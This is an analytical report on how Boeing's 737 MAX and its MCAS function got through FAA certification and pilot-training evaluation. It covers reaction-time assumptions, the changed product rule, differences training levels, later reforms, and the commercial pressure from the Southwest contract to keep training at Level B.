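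The FAA had little chance of discovering the omission from the paperwork, because Boeing had not added the low-speed function to its certification plans or preliminary safety assessment. The FAA had originally retained approval of two safety assessments that covered MCAS, but it gave up both near the end of the programme. In December 2016 it accepted Boeing's assessment of the stabilizer system and delegated the approval to Boeing's unit. In January 2017 it rejected the assessment of the automatic flight system because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the aircraft two months later.

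### Four seconds or ten

The danger of a false activation depended largely on how quickly pilots responded. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. These times set how long test pilots, who know what is about to go wrong, wait before they recover. Manufacturers appear to use the same four seconds to predict how quickly airline pilots will respond. For the MAX, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond before the stabilizer had moved much more than one degree, and would then have no trouble overcoming the movement.

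In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS in a simulator. The pilot found the result "catastrophic" because there was no way to stop the aircraft from going too fast. The result concerned the original high-speed function, since the redesign came more than three years later. From July 2015, Boeing cited the result in its internal requirements for MCAS, next to a typical reaction time of about four seconds. The House Committee found that Boeing updated this record six times by 2018 and never gave the result to the FAA.

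One slow response is weak evidence of how often pilots would be slow, and four seconds may well have been typical in Boeing's simulator. But even uncommon slow responses matter because the target for catastrophic failures is so strict. Suppose that a fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, the limit for a major failure, and that one pilot in 100 responds too slowly to save the aircraft. The fault would then cause a crash once in 10 million flight hours, 100 times the target rate. Boeing needed either strong evidence that slow responses were extremely rare or a design that did not depend on quick ones.

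If Boeing had classed a false MCAS activation as catastrophic, it could not have justified relying on one sensor. Its analysis included a "hazardous" MCAS failure, which was allowed no more than once in 10 million flight hours. To meet this limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant, less common flying conditions. A system that failed once in 10,000 hours could then pass. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not intended for this calculation. The figure also made less sense after the redesign, because a false sensor reading could now activate MCAS during an ordinary climb.

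The panel found no studies to support the four-second guidance. The three-second reaction time goes back at least to 1968, when pilots monitored their autopilots constantly. A NASA study found that working airline pilots took substantially longer to recognise and respond to abnormal events, even ones they expected. But under the guidance, a manufacturer has to justify its assumed recognition time only if it is shorter than one second.

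Boeing also paid too little attention to the other warnings that a faulty angle-of-attack sensor could set off, which might distract pilots from the moving stabilizer. It reused assumptions from earlier programmes about how crews respond to false sensor data, and did not fully assess crews' workload when the same failure also activated MCAS. Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to section 25.1302, the standard on equipment that pilots use, so it designed no human-factors tests for MCAS.

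### Why the sensor escaped attention

Each MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare their readings, so it could not detect when one was wrong. This was partly because MCAS was built into speed trim, which had a single channel. MCAS was therefore an extension of the older system in design as well as in description, and it inherited an architecture poorly suited to its greater power.

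The changed product rule directs attention to a change and the areas it affects. Boeing had not changed the sensors since the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect how they worked, but a fault in one of them could now cause MCAS to move the stabilizer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review therefore recommended that manufacturers also examine "areas affecting a change".

The panel regarded the sensors as unaffected, though the existing rule arguably already covered them. An area that needs new findings counts as affected, and the old findings about sensor failures assumed that a false reading could not do so much harm. The panel itself found that MCAS had invalidated earlier assumptions about how crews would respond to some of these failures. But neither Boeing nor its reviewers interpreted the rule as covering the sensors, so it would be unwise to rely on that interpretation.

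Boeing's separate study of combined failures missed the problem for another reason. For the angle-of-attack system, engineers had analysed only the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false data. They considered this catastrophic, the highest class, even without MCAS, so they did not update the study when they added MCAS. But MCAS had made a fault in one sensor far more dangerous, and such a fault is much more likely than simultaneous faults in two. Boeing did not notice the increased danger because it had not analysed the single fault separately.

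In December 2015, one of Boeing's authorized representatives asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. In June 2016, an adviser asked a colleague what would happen if the angle-of-attack data were faulty, and the colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. It did not shut down on either accident flight. According to the House Committee, when the MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS, he did not know that it depended on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

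### The joint authorities' proposed review

Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the rule's process was effective for discrete changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, system integration or human factors. Boeing had presented each change and its affected areas separately, and had shown compliance one regulation at a time. That method may work well for a new seat or bracket, but it was poorly suited to MCAS because the danger came from how a sensor, software, the stabilizer and the pilots interacted.

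Members of the panel recommended reversing the starting assumption, so that a manufacturer would treat a change as affecting the whole aircraft, including its pilots and maintenance crew, until it showed otherwise. During certification, it would have to review the whole aircraft, with failure analyses that took the pilots into account. For a new function, it would write a new hazard assessment and use it to improve the design, instead of updating an old assessment to describe a design already chosen. The work would be proportionate to the effect of the change. Regulators would also develop criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer support modern safety improvements and needed a redesign or a new type certificate.

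The FAA's review of the grounded MAX provides some evidence that this approach works. When Boeing and the FAA examined MCAS in an integrated safety analysis, they found another possible failure, in a flight control computer, that was extremely unlikely but would have required pilots to intervene promptly to save the aircraft. Boeing added a monitor that detects and stops faulty stabilizer commands. It also changed MCAS to use both sensors, to activate only once for each high-angle event, and to stop while the pilots still had enough elevator movement to control the aircraft.

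The FAA made every finding on the MCAS changes itself and spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. At about 2,000 hours per person per year, that is more than a year's work for all 24 engineers in the office that oversaw Boeing. Reviewing a new derivative might take less work, because the FAA wouldn't be investigating two crashes, or more work, because the review would cover more than one function. Either way, the FAA would probably need more staff or have to delegate much of the review to the manufacturer.

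A thorough review also achieves little if managers reject its results. In 1997, while considering the risk that fragments from a bursting engine could cut the rudder cable on the Next Generation 737, the FAA told Boeing that new engines or more thrust would require another look at the separation and duplication of the flight controls. The MAX had new engines, but in 2016 the FAA offered Boeing a way to show compliance without changing the design. At least six FAA specialists refused to agree. In January 2017 an expert panel found that the method fell short of the minimum level of safety, and an oversight board supported the panel. FAA management still found the aircraft compliant, although at least 18 FAA officials had recommended otherwise, by the House Committee's count. Better methods for finding affected areas would not have helped, because the FAA had identified this one nearly two decades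 earlier.

### Whether later reforms would have caught MCAS

In 2023 the FAA adopted a policy that requires manufacturers to class changes to key flight controls as major rather than minor. The policy would probably have made little difference to MCAS, because the FAA had already found the MAX to be a significant change and Boeing enlarged MCAS before the FAA had approved any version of it. The policy would be more useful if a manufacturer wanted to extend a similar function on an aircraft already in service.

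The FAA's system safety rule of August 2024 addresses the problem more directly. An advisory group had recommended the changes in 2001, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review complained that the delay let manufacturers keep using "geriatric guidance". The new rule expressly forbids designs in which a single failure can be catastrophic. It would have ruled out MCAS's dependence on one sensor if Boeing had classified a false activation as catastrophic, but Boeing had not. A manufacturer that assumes pilots will respond quickly can still arrive at a less severe classification unless the FAA challenges that assumption.

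The panel's recommendation on response times would have been a more direct remedy. The panel wanted manufacturers to justify and validate the time they assumed for each failure, accounting for everything else happening on the flight deck. Boeing would then have had to explain the 10-second result. For the MAX's return to service, the FAA went further and required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

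In its 2024 report, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee proposed a more detailed method for finding affected areas. The manufacturer would start with characteristics of the whole aircraft, such as handling and crew workload, then trace the effects of the change down to individual components and back up again. It would repeat this as the design matured. The committee also proposed broadening the definition of an affected area to include operational effects as well as physical and functional ones.

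Repeating the assessment would have given Boeing a reason to look at MCAS again in 2016. But under this method the manufacturer judges what needs revising, and Boeing considered updating its safety assessment and decided against it. The FAA would have been more likely to notice the change to MCAS if Boeing had been required to submit a new list of affected areas whenever it changed how far, how fast or when a function could move a control surface.

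The committee also wants the FAA to identify standards that protect the whole aircraft, including those on human factors, crew alerting and system safety. When a change triggers one of these standards, the manufacturer would consider applying it to unchanged parts of the aircraft too. Boeing might then have tested how pilots coped with MCAS and the aircraft's warnings together. But the manufacturer could limit the extra work if it was out of proportion to the safety benefit. In the committee's example, a new winglet triggers a newer standard on metal fatigue, and applying it to the whole structure would bring a medium safety benefit. The committee judges this impractical and applies the standard only to the wing spar.

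The last part of the method is a check for anything the manufacturer has missed. It involves listing the ways an affected function could fail, identifying every system that could contribute, and considering whether to add those systems to the affected areas. This step seems the most likely to have caught the angle-of-attack sensor. The committee demonstrates it on a stability augmentation function, the same general kind of function as MCAS, and finds that the air data system could contribute to a loss of control. It then leaves that system out of the affected areas because the change does not physically or functionally affect it.

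Angle-of-attack sensors commonly supply data to that system, so the committee's example repeats the reasoning that kept the sensors out of the MAX's review. The example is only a brief illustration, and the committee asked for time to develop one that dealt properly with human factors. A manufacturer that followed the brief example could still miss the same problem. The panel's phrase "areas affecting a change" would have avoided this, but the committee left it out of its proposed definition.

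The FAA's June 2026 proposal to modernise its airliner standards would write the most common special conditions and exemptions into the general rules. The FAA expects this to make certification faster and cheaper without reducing safety, according to AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates*. Many of the requirements concern cabin layouts, evacuation, signs and security (NATA, *FAA Proposes Updates to Transport Airplane Certification Standards*, 2026). The FAA (2026) later extended the comment period after people asked for more time to analyse the proposal, and in mid-September it still listed no final rule.

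The proposal to codify existing special conditions would not have caught MCAS, because the FAA had never written one for a function like it. It could help indirectly if engineers who now write routine conditions for cabin doors spent that time on unusual flight controls. They would still have to find out that a control was unusual, and on the MAX they relied on Boeing's description.

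## How regulators decide what training pilots need for a new variant

The Flight Standardization Board that set pilots' training for the 737 MAX also relied on Boeing's description of the aircraft. The board compares a new variant with an aircraft the pilots already fly, starting from the manufacturer's list of differences. The resulting course for the MAX included no simulator training and did not mention MCAS.

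### The list of differences

The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), the latest revision of Advisory Circular 120-53, sets out the current procedure. The law requires an airline to give pilots moving to a variant the same training as newcomers to the type, unless the FAA finds that they do not need some of it. Much of the board's work is therefore deciding what experienced pilots can skip.

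The manufacturer names a base aircraft, which pilots already fly, and a candidate aircraft, which is the new variant. It then drafts a differences table with a row for each change to the equipment or to a manoeuvre. For each change, the manufacturer notes whether it affects flight characteristics or procedures and proposes levels of training and checking. The manufacturer also proposes the tests and agrees with the FAA beforehand on how to interpret the possible results. The board can accept these proposals or impose stricter requirements.

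Training has five lettered levels. Their letters are easy to confuse with those used to grade full flight simulators, which run from A to D.

| Level | Form of training | Minimum device | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reading a bulletin or a revised manual page | None | The difference is obvious, or forgetting it would do no harm |
| B | A lecture, video or computer lesson | None | Systems work in similar ways, but pilots need to understand the difference |
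| C | Practice on one system or procedure | An interactive computer program or a simple training device | Pilots need hands-on skill with a particular system |
| D | Practice at flying tasks in real time | A more capable training device that can reproduce manoeuvres | Pilots must combine several skills |
| E | Practice in realistic flight conditions | A Level C or D full flight simulator, or the aircraft | Large differences, usually in handling |

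The minimum training level for a pair of aircraft is the highest level in their differences table. Forty Level B differences therefore still give a minimum of Level B, although learning forty things at once may be harder than learning one. The 2025 revision addresses this by having the board consider the number of changes and their combined effect. It also calls for a base aircraft that shows the changes made over the design's whole life.

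### The comparison tests

The board runs its tests with pilots who are current on the base aircraft and have had no training on the candidate. If the manufacturer expects only Level A or B differences, it can propose a test called T1. The pilots first take a flight check in the base aircraft to establish how well they normally perform, then a check in the candidate that covers the differences. If they do well enough, the board assigns Level A or B.

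A manufacturer that expects larger differences can go directly to T2, which compares handling. The pilots fly selected normal and emergency manoeuvres in both aircraft, still without training on the new one. A safety pilot may run checklists and set up systems but may not help with the handling. If the pilots cannot fly the manoeuvres acceptably, the board assigns Level E and a separate type rating.

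If they pass, the board uses T3 to test the proposed training. The pilots take the manufacturer's course and a check, and then fly as they would for an airline, with realistic routes, weather and air traffic control. This last part should reveal mistakes that a short check would miss. The remaining tests cover full courses for new types (T5) and requirements for recent practice (T4 and T6).

These tests give handling special weight because federal rules for pilots define an aircraft type to include modifications that "do not change its handling or flight characteristics". The definition does not mention how the aircraft behaves when a new system fails.

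### When pilots need a separate rating

Variants on one type certificate get the same type rating if the training differences are no greater than Level D. Aircraft of the same make with different certificates get different ratings, but the FAA can treat those ratings as common if the differences are no greater than Level D. Level E normally leads to a separate rating. The FAA allows exceptions for equipment such as head-up displays, which may require simulator practice but not a separate rating.

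An aircraft's certificate depends on how much evidence about the design carries over from an earlier aircraft, while the pilot rating depends on how much of a pilot's skill does. The Boeing 757 and 767 have separate certificates but share a pilot rating. Boeing certified the 747-400 as a derivative of the earlier 747s, but the FAA cites its rating as an example of one that names a particular series. The 747-400 has a crew of two, whereas the earlier 747s also carried a flight engineer, so its pilots had to work differently even though much of the aircraft was familiar to engineers.

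### The step from the Next Generation to the MAX

The board evaluated the MAX in July and August 2016 under the FAA's (2013) edition of the circular. According to the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* (2020), the board used the T2 and T3 tests to compare the 737-8 with the 737-800, a Next Generation model. It found the differences course suitable, and Level B became the minimum training level.

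Using this method, the board arrived at Level B because the handling comparison gave it no reason to assign Level E and no difference in the table required more than Level B. The table in the 2020 report has more than 40 entries. It lists the longer nose landing gear at Level A, and the new cockpit displays and electrically signalled spoilers at Level B.

By this measure, moving to the MAX was easier than moving between earlier generations of the 737. Pilots going from the original 737 to the Next Generation need Level D training, and those from the second generation need Level C or D, depending on the displays. The 2020 report marks a direct move from either of the two oldest generations to the MAX as "not evaluated", although all four generations share the B-737 rating. As with the type certificate, the FAA compared the MAX with the previous version. Comparing it with the original would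 probably have led to at least Level D training, since the step to the Next Generation alone required that, but Level D would not have changed the rating.

The House Transportation Committee found that Level B training was a design objective for the MAX, and Boeing had promised one airline a discount if pilots needed more training than that. Keeping the cockpits similar had a safety benefit for pilots of mixed fleets, but Boeing had a commercial interest in the result and also wrote the first draft of the list on which the result depended.

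### How MCAS disappeared from the manuals

The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) explains that Boeing designed MCAS to keep the MAX's handling consistent with that of earlier 737s. A pilot comparing the handling of the MAX and an earlier 737 would therefore notice less difference if MCAS was working well.

In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training. He argued that pilots would not notice the function, which would operate only far outside normal flight. That argument was reasonable for the original high-speed version of MCAS but much weaker for the version that Boeing's managers had approved the same day. In January 2017, he also asked the FAA to delete MCAS from the board's draft report. The report that the board published that July did not mention MCAS, and neither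 did the revision of October 17, 2018, twelve days before the Lion Air crash.

In *Statement of Michael Stumo*, Stumo (2020) told a Senate committee that this was part of an effort to hide MCAS and avoid simulator training. He quoted a 2016 message in which the technical pilot wrote of "jedi-mind tricking regulators" into accepting less training. Stumo was not a neutral witness, because his daughter died in the Ethiopian Airlines crash, but the message he quoted came from Boeing. A federal jury acquitted the technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

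The board did not know about the redesign when it tested the MAX three to five months later. Some FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, although Boeing had left it out of the certification documents. But The National reported that the staff responsible for approving the level of pilot training told the Transportation Department's inspector general they did not know. The inspector general blamed poor communication within the FAA and between the FAA and Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020). Deception by Boeing is therefore an incomplete explanation, because some FAA staff had information that the board needed but did not receive.

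Investigators also questioned the board members' qualifications. FAA auditors found that 16 of 22 inspectors in two offices had not completed a required formal course. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *FAA misled Congress on Boeing 737 Max, probe finds* (2019), the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistle-blower complaints, said that the three members of the MAX board were among the 16. Fortune (2019) reported that the FAA denied misleading Congress about their qualifications. Better-trained members might have asked harder questions about the stabilizer, but training alone probably would not have led them to discover a redesign nobody had mentioned.

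### How other authorities approached it

Brazil's aviation authority listed MCAS among the differences between the two generations before the crashes, according to press reports in 2019, so Brazilian pilots had a better chance of knowing that the function existed. But the entry could only be as informative as Boeing's account of the function, which did not prepare pilots for repeated false activations.

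Transport Canada uses three rating designators for the 737 family, while the FAA uses one. The family has four generations, so at least two of them share a designator even in Canada. Canada harmonises its evaluations with those of the United States, Europe and Brazil as far as possible. This saves manufacturers from repeating tests, but it also means that an error by one authority can spread to the others.

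In Europe, an aircraft's operational suitability data include the minimum training for its pilots and training for the maintenance staff who certify work on it. The European Commission amended its certification rules so that EASA could approve these data during type certification. EASA may issue the type certificate before it approves the data, but the manufacturer must complete the data before anyone needs to use them.

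The American board's report is less closely tied to the design, because the FAA does not approve it as part of the type certificate. In Europe, the manufacturer is formally responsible for keeping the training data consistent with the design, and one agency approves both. This should reduce the risk that the people who set the training miss a late design change, but only if the agency understands what the changed function can do. Europe already had this system when EASA approved the MAX, and EASA still did not require simulator training on MCAS.

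### From a computer lesson to a simulator

The FAA first responded to the Lion Air crash with written instructions. On November 7, 2018, it ordered airlines to add to the flight manual a revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer, meaning one that keeps moving when it should not. Relying on this was defensible because pilots of earlier 737s already learned a runaway stabilizer procedure that could stop MCAS. Four months after the order, the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed. The accident does not prove that simulator practice would have saved the flight, but it is strong evidence against assuming that a revised procedure was enough.

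In March 2019, the month of that crash, the board tested an early version of Boeing's revised software. According to the FAA, pilots in simulators compared the Next Generation with the MAX as they approached a stall, recovered from steep banks, escaped windshear, and avoided terrain, both with MCAS working and with it failed. The board found no difference in handling in either condition and concluded that pilots needed ground training but no flight training. AVweb's *FAA Posts Updated MAX Training Requirements* reported on the resulting draft, which added MCAS to the topics for special emphasis but still required no simulator session.

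In those tests, "failed" meant that MCAS and the speed trim system were not operating. The board's results were reassuring about whether pilots could manage without MCAS, but the danger on the accident flights came from MCAS operating when it should not have been. Boeing was changing the software to prevent this, which may explain why the board did not test for it. Still, the tests gave little evidence of how pilots would cope if the new protection failed.

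Boeing had to modify the software several more times, so the board evaluated the training again in September 2020 with the authorities of Brazil, Canada and Europe. This time they agreed that every MAX pilot needed simulator training. The FAA published the draft report for comment on October 6, with an addendum identifying three possible refinements to the checklist for unreliable airspeed, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020). It issued the final report on November 16.

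The ground training covers MCAS, the conditions in which it operates, and how the cockpit alerts pilots to its failure. Pilots also study seven emergency checklists and the effect of airspeed on how hard it is to trim by hand. In the simulator, they complete five exercises:

- Each pilot sees MCAS activate near or during a stall and then recovers.
- Each pilot deals with a runaway stabilizer and trims the aircraft by hand.
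- Each pilot trims by hand during an approach, a go-around and a return to level flight.
- One pilot handles an activation of the new monitor that stops faulty stabilizer commands, and the exercise continues to a landing.
- One pilot handles a false high angle-of-attack reading on take-off, which makes the airspeed unreliable and sets off several warnings, and then flies a go-around or missed approach.

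Airlines may use a Next Generation simulator for the two exercises on manual trim and the runaway stabilizer, but the others require a MAX simulator. Pilots must repeat the runaway stabilizer training at least every 36 months. The boards also added simulator training for pilots who fly only the Next Generation because, the FAA told its inspectors, its warning, air-data and stabilizer trim systems resemble those of the MAX. The comparison therefore exposed a gap in training for the older aircraft too, although a table of differences does not list weaknesses that both aircraft share.

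Despite the new simulator sessions, the 2020 differences table still lists MCAS at Level B and records no change to flight characteristics or procedures. The FAA added the sessions as "special training" through a footnote marked E*. This kept the MAX on the existing type rating, whereas an ordinary Level E finding would normally have required a separate one. The distinction is defensible because pilots needed to practise a few specific failures, not relearn how to fly the aircraft. But it is odd that MCAS, the function behind two fatal crashes, has the same training level as a relocated flap indicator.

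### What the airline crews tested

The FAA and Boeing also observed four airline crews, three from the United States and one from abroad, in a simulator with the revised software. Each crew had a captain and a first officer, and their experience varied. They faced at least four of seven scenarios, which included an angle-of-attack vane breaking off just after take-off and a flight computer issuing false trim commands. Nobody told the crews which actions to take. Specialists from Europe and Canada also observed the sessions.

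These sessions tested the cockpit design, the pilots' workload, and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, but not whether the new course taught pilots what they needed, which was the joint board's job to test. Four crews are also far too few to measure how often pilots make a rare mistake. Still, the sessions were closer to the accident conditions than the board's earlier handling comparisons were, because the crews had to work out what had gone wrong.

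The FAA also tested a suggestion from foreign authorities that pilots should be able to silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker. Six FAA pilots tried variations of this in 42 simulator runs. They eventually pulled the right breaker, but they couldn't do it with their belts properly fastened, and it distracted them too much from flying. One had to leave his seat. These problems would have been easy to miss in a written list of procedures. The FAA rejected the procedure because it thought the new hazards outweighed the benefit of a quieter cockpit.

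### The 2020 act and the revised circular

ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, reported that the board had generally used FAA inspectors as test subjects. Inspectors are experienced pilots who know they are taking part in an evaluation. Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations* explains that Section 128 of the 2020 certification act requires the board to include airline pilots in its tests. Under the 2025 circular, these pilots must vary in experience and come from both American and foreign airlines expected to operate the aircraft. The requirement covers airliners with 30 or more passenger seats and freighters derived from them.

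The manufacturer still proposes the airline pilots, and the board decides whether to accept them. The two sides also agree on how many pilots to test. The board can reject a poor selection, but a manufacturer would have reason to suggest capable pilots from well-run airlines. The FAA could reduce the risk of an unrepresentative group by choosing from a larger pool of names supplied by airlines.

Under the circular, manufacturers should now also give the board more information about failures. If engineers classify a failure as less severe because they expect pilots to intervene, the manufacturer should tell the board what pilots need to learn to do so. For larger airliners, it should also explain how long it expects pilots to take and why. Both provisions exclude failures that the manufacturer has already "proven or studied" through operating experience. This could be a problem for derivatives,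 because a company that regards a new function as an extension of an old one might argue that the old function's years of service exempt the new one.

A separate provision has no such exclusion and fits MCAS closely. It covers systems that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and software that an aircraft needs to meet the handling standards. If a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the manufacturer should describe how the system works and how it can fail. Boeing had classed one MCAS failure as hazardous, so it would have had to tell the board about the function. The board might still not have learned of the more powerful version, because Boeing did not update its failure analysis after the redesign.

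The five levels have changed little. ACT ARC complained that the previous edition's levels and device requirements did not reflect advances in training methods and simulation. The 2025 revision adopted several of the committee's recommendations, but it describes each level in nearly the same way as the 2020 report on the 737.

### Failures that a comparison can miss

The method works best when pilots can see a difference and encounter it in ordinary flying. If a switch has moved or the aircraft needs a firmer pull on landing, test pilots will probably notice, and the board can decide how much practice other pilots need. Pilots could not see MCAS, and for most of them it never activated. When it worked as intended, test pilots had less reason to ask about it after a handling test.

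The method takes failures into account. Pilots fly emergency manoeuvres in T2, and the circular tells the board to consider the likelihood and consequences of failures, and how quickly pilots will discover them, when it chooses scenarios for T3. But the board can only choose failures it knows about. In 2016 it had no reason to simulate false MCAS activations, because it did not know that the function could move the stabilizer so far.

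A board also can't solve the problem by training pilots for everything, because a modern airliner can fail in more ways than any course could cover. The Joint Authorities Technical Review asked how training could prepare pilots for failures they had never met. Its members preferred to remove hazards through design and rely less on pilots. The board could still use its simulator time better by concentrating on automatic functions that move the flight controls. Before setting the training level, it could test airline pilots on a false activation of each function without warning them. If pilots had responded slowly to a false MCAS activation, that would have been evidence for more training, and probably also for a safer design.

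## Contracts and competition that rewarded avoiding new training

The FAA board's decision on training for the 737 MAX affected how much Boeing would earn from the aircraft. In December 2011, a month before it applied for approval of the 737-8, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines compensation if pilots could not move freely between the old model and the new one. Boeing then made short training a requirement for the design, and its staff defended that requirement against engineers, regulators and at least one airline.

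### The decision to re-engine the 737

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its single-aisle airliner with new, more efficient engines. Boeing had not yet decided whether to respond with a new aircraft or another derivative. According to GE Aviation, Boeing and the engine maker CFM had spent several years studying engines for both a re-engined 737 and a possible replacement. In July 2011 American Airlines announced an order for hundreds of single-aisle aircraft, split between Airbus and Boeing. Boeing's share included 100 re-engined 737s, a model its board had not yet approved. Boeing launched it as the 737 MAX the following month.

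The American order probably hastened the decision but may not have determined it. Boeing had begun developing and marketing the MAX by about June 2011, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Mark A. Forkner* (2021), the indictment of Boeing's former chief technical pilot. A new aircraft would have taken longer to develop, and Airbus would have been selling the A320neo in the meantime. By the end of 2011, Boeing had commitments for more than 900 MAX aircraft from 13 customers.

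### What a single pool of pilots is worth

HeraldNet reported that Southwest flew only 737s, which simplified its maintenance, pilot training and scheduling. When the airline later considered buying the Airbus A220, it faced higher maintenance and training costs for a second type, according to IndustryWeek. The MAX would preserve Southwest's advantage only if the same pilots could fly both it and the Next Generation. The former head of the MAX programme gave the example of a pilot who flies one model from Houston to Kansas City and the other from Kansas City to Detroit. If only some pilots had qualified on the MAX, the airline would have had to match crews to aircraft, and a late change of aircraft could have left a flight without a crew.

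Simulators were also scarce. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a count of 34 full-motion MAX simulators worldwide in January 2020. Southwest had three for nearly 10,000 pilots, and American had one for its 4,200 737 pilots. If each pair of pilots needed one three-hour session and each simulator could run 20 hours a day, American would have needed about 315 days to train everyone, and Southwest about 250. The Committee thought the process could take years, which is plausible if the simulators were also used for other purposes.

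The shortage was worse when the MAX entered service in May 2017. Boeing's supplier did not announce delivery of the first full flight simulator for the MAX until that November, so a simulator requirement could have kept finished aircraft on the ground. The chief technical pilot had warned the programme's leaders of this risk in February 2015, saying that anything above Level B, the highest level that needs no training device, would be "unrecoverable" for some early customers. Boeing had probably contributed to the shortage, because airlines that expected a computer course had little reason to order simulators early.

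### The Southwest contract

Boeing (2011) announced on December 13 that Southwest had placed the first firm order for the MAX, for 150 aircraft. Southwest later described two of the contract's terms in a letter to the House Committee. Boeing would pay $1 million for each MAX it delivered if Southwest's pilots could not, for any reason, fly the MAX and the Next Generation interchangeably. If the FAA required simulator training or more than ten hours of training of any kind, Boeing would also reimburse the direct training costs beyond ten hours.

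The first promise is usually described as a refund that Boeing would owe if the FAA required simulators, as in AviationPros' *Boeing's Former Chief Technical Pilot on 737 MAX Indicted on Fraud Charges*, and the Committee interprets it the same way. But Southwest described the condition as interchangeability, and pilots who had completed a simulator session could presumably have flown both models. A short simulator course might therefore have triggered only the reimbursement. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question because the published contract documents are heavily redacted. In Southwest Airlines' *Supplemental Agreement No. 7*, for example, the prices are blacked out.

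On the Committee's interpretation, Boeing risked $150 million on the original firm order. By October 2019 Southwest had 34 MAX aircraft, firm orders for 246 more, and options on another 115. The Committee's figure of nearly $400 million covers all 395. Boeing would have owed nothing on the options unless Southwest exercised them, and without them the total is $280 million.

These sums are large, but they would not have ruined the programme. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so a $1 million payment would have cut the profit on each aircraft by about 7 or 8 per cent. Boeing probably stood to lose more than this overall, since it had told all its customers to expect no more than Level B training. As the indictment notes, airlines can also bargain for a lower price if they expect higher training costs, so Boeing would have had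 a reason to keep training short even without the Southwest clause.

Boeing's attempt to avoid these costs was a poor bargain. In 2020, Southwest disclosed receiving $428 million from Boeing in initial compensation for the grounding, more than the largest estimate of what the clause could have cost.

### Level B as a design objective

The MAX's former chief project engineer told the House Committee that Level B "was a design objective". In a May 2013 email, he had told senior colleagues that Level B differences training must take no more than 16 hours. One of the risks he listed was a change to the autopilot that resulted from adding MCAS. Within weeks, other employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of the speed trim system. The engineer said in 2020 that he did not recall MCAS ever being a concern for training, which seems inconsistent with his email.

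Boeing expected the finished course to take less than four hours, and the FAA estimated about two, so a lesson on MCAS would have fitted easily within the 10-hour limit in the Southwest contract. The commercial danger was that the FAA might learn enough about MCAS to require simulator training. Boeing therefore had more reason to limit what it said about MCAS than to limit the time pilots spent studying it.

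Boeing also announced in a July 2014 press release that Next Generation pilots would not need a simulator course. The FAA had not agreed to this, and its evaluation was still two years away. An employee of the supplier Rockwell Collins later asked the agency whether it had agreed.

The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group in Seattle, which convened the board, objected at first. In May 2015 it listed six new systems that might need more than Level B training, and it thought at least two of them would require a full flight simulator. MCAS was not on the list. The group also complained that Boeing had argued for three years that it could not meet the latest certification standards because of their effect on pilot training. Boeing had used a similar argument to keep the old crew-alerting system. Boeing's training target therefore also affected which safety standards the aircraft met.

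The FAA eventually accepted Level B training for all six systems because it believed Boeing had resolved its concerns. That level may have been right for some of them. The Committee's evidence shows that Boeing pressed hard for the decision, but not that each system required simulator training.

### Synthetic airspeed

An airliner normally calculates its airspeed from air pressure measured through tubes and ports on its exterior. If these fail, pilots may lose a reliable speed reading. Boeing's 787 already had a synthetic airspeed system, which estimates the speed from other data, including satellite measurements of ground speed, the last known wind, and the angle of attack.

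In February 2013 Boeing staff discussed adding synthetic airspeed to the MAX. According to internal emails that Boeing later gave to Congress, a technical pilot warned that it would drastically alter the checklist for unreliable airspeed, part of which pilots must know from memory, and that making it standard "would likely jeopardize the Program directive to maintain Level B training". A year later an internal Boeing document listed synthetic airspeed among eight proposed design changes to reduce accidents caused by loss of control. The MAX entered service without it.

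This is the clearest case of the training target counting against a safety feature, because an employee wrote down the reason in an email at the time. But the email records only an objection, not the decision to reject the system. Another employee had said the system would be difficult to install on the 737, and the Committee found that management rejected it partly because of its cost. The training target probably contributed to the decision, but nobody has shown that Boeing would have installed the system without it.

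It is also uncertain whether the system would have helped on the accident flights. Because it relied partly on the angle of attack, its failure could have alerted pilots to a faulty sensor. The Committee thought this might have given the Lion Air crew another clue. The Ethiopian Airlines crew had already diagnosed the problem correctly and still crashed, so a clue might not have been enough.

### How the target affected the evidence

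The emails also show how Boeing prepared its case for the FAA. In July 2014 the chief technical pilot asked how quickly colleagues could produce a basic course on the Roll Command Alerting System, which warns pilots about excessive bank and related problems. He wanted to use the course in a human-factors study "to prove to the FAA" that the system needed no more than Level B training. He therefore had a desired result before anyone had trained a pilot, although a manufacturer may reasonably test a claim it hopes to make.

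That month he also chose the checklist approach that posed the least risk to Level B. The checklist would tell pilots what was wrong and leave the correction to general guidance on trimming the aircraft. Boeing would have to "sell this as very intuitive basic pilot skill". A colleague feared that the skill was no longer intuitive for younger pilots or those who relied heavily on automation. The technical pilot replied that this was probably true, but that the training requirement limited their options. He called this "a bad excuse" and said he was under pressure to comply.

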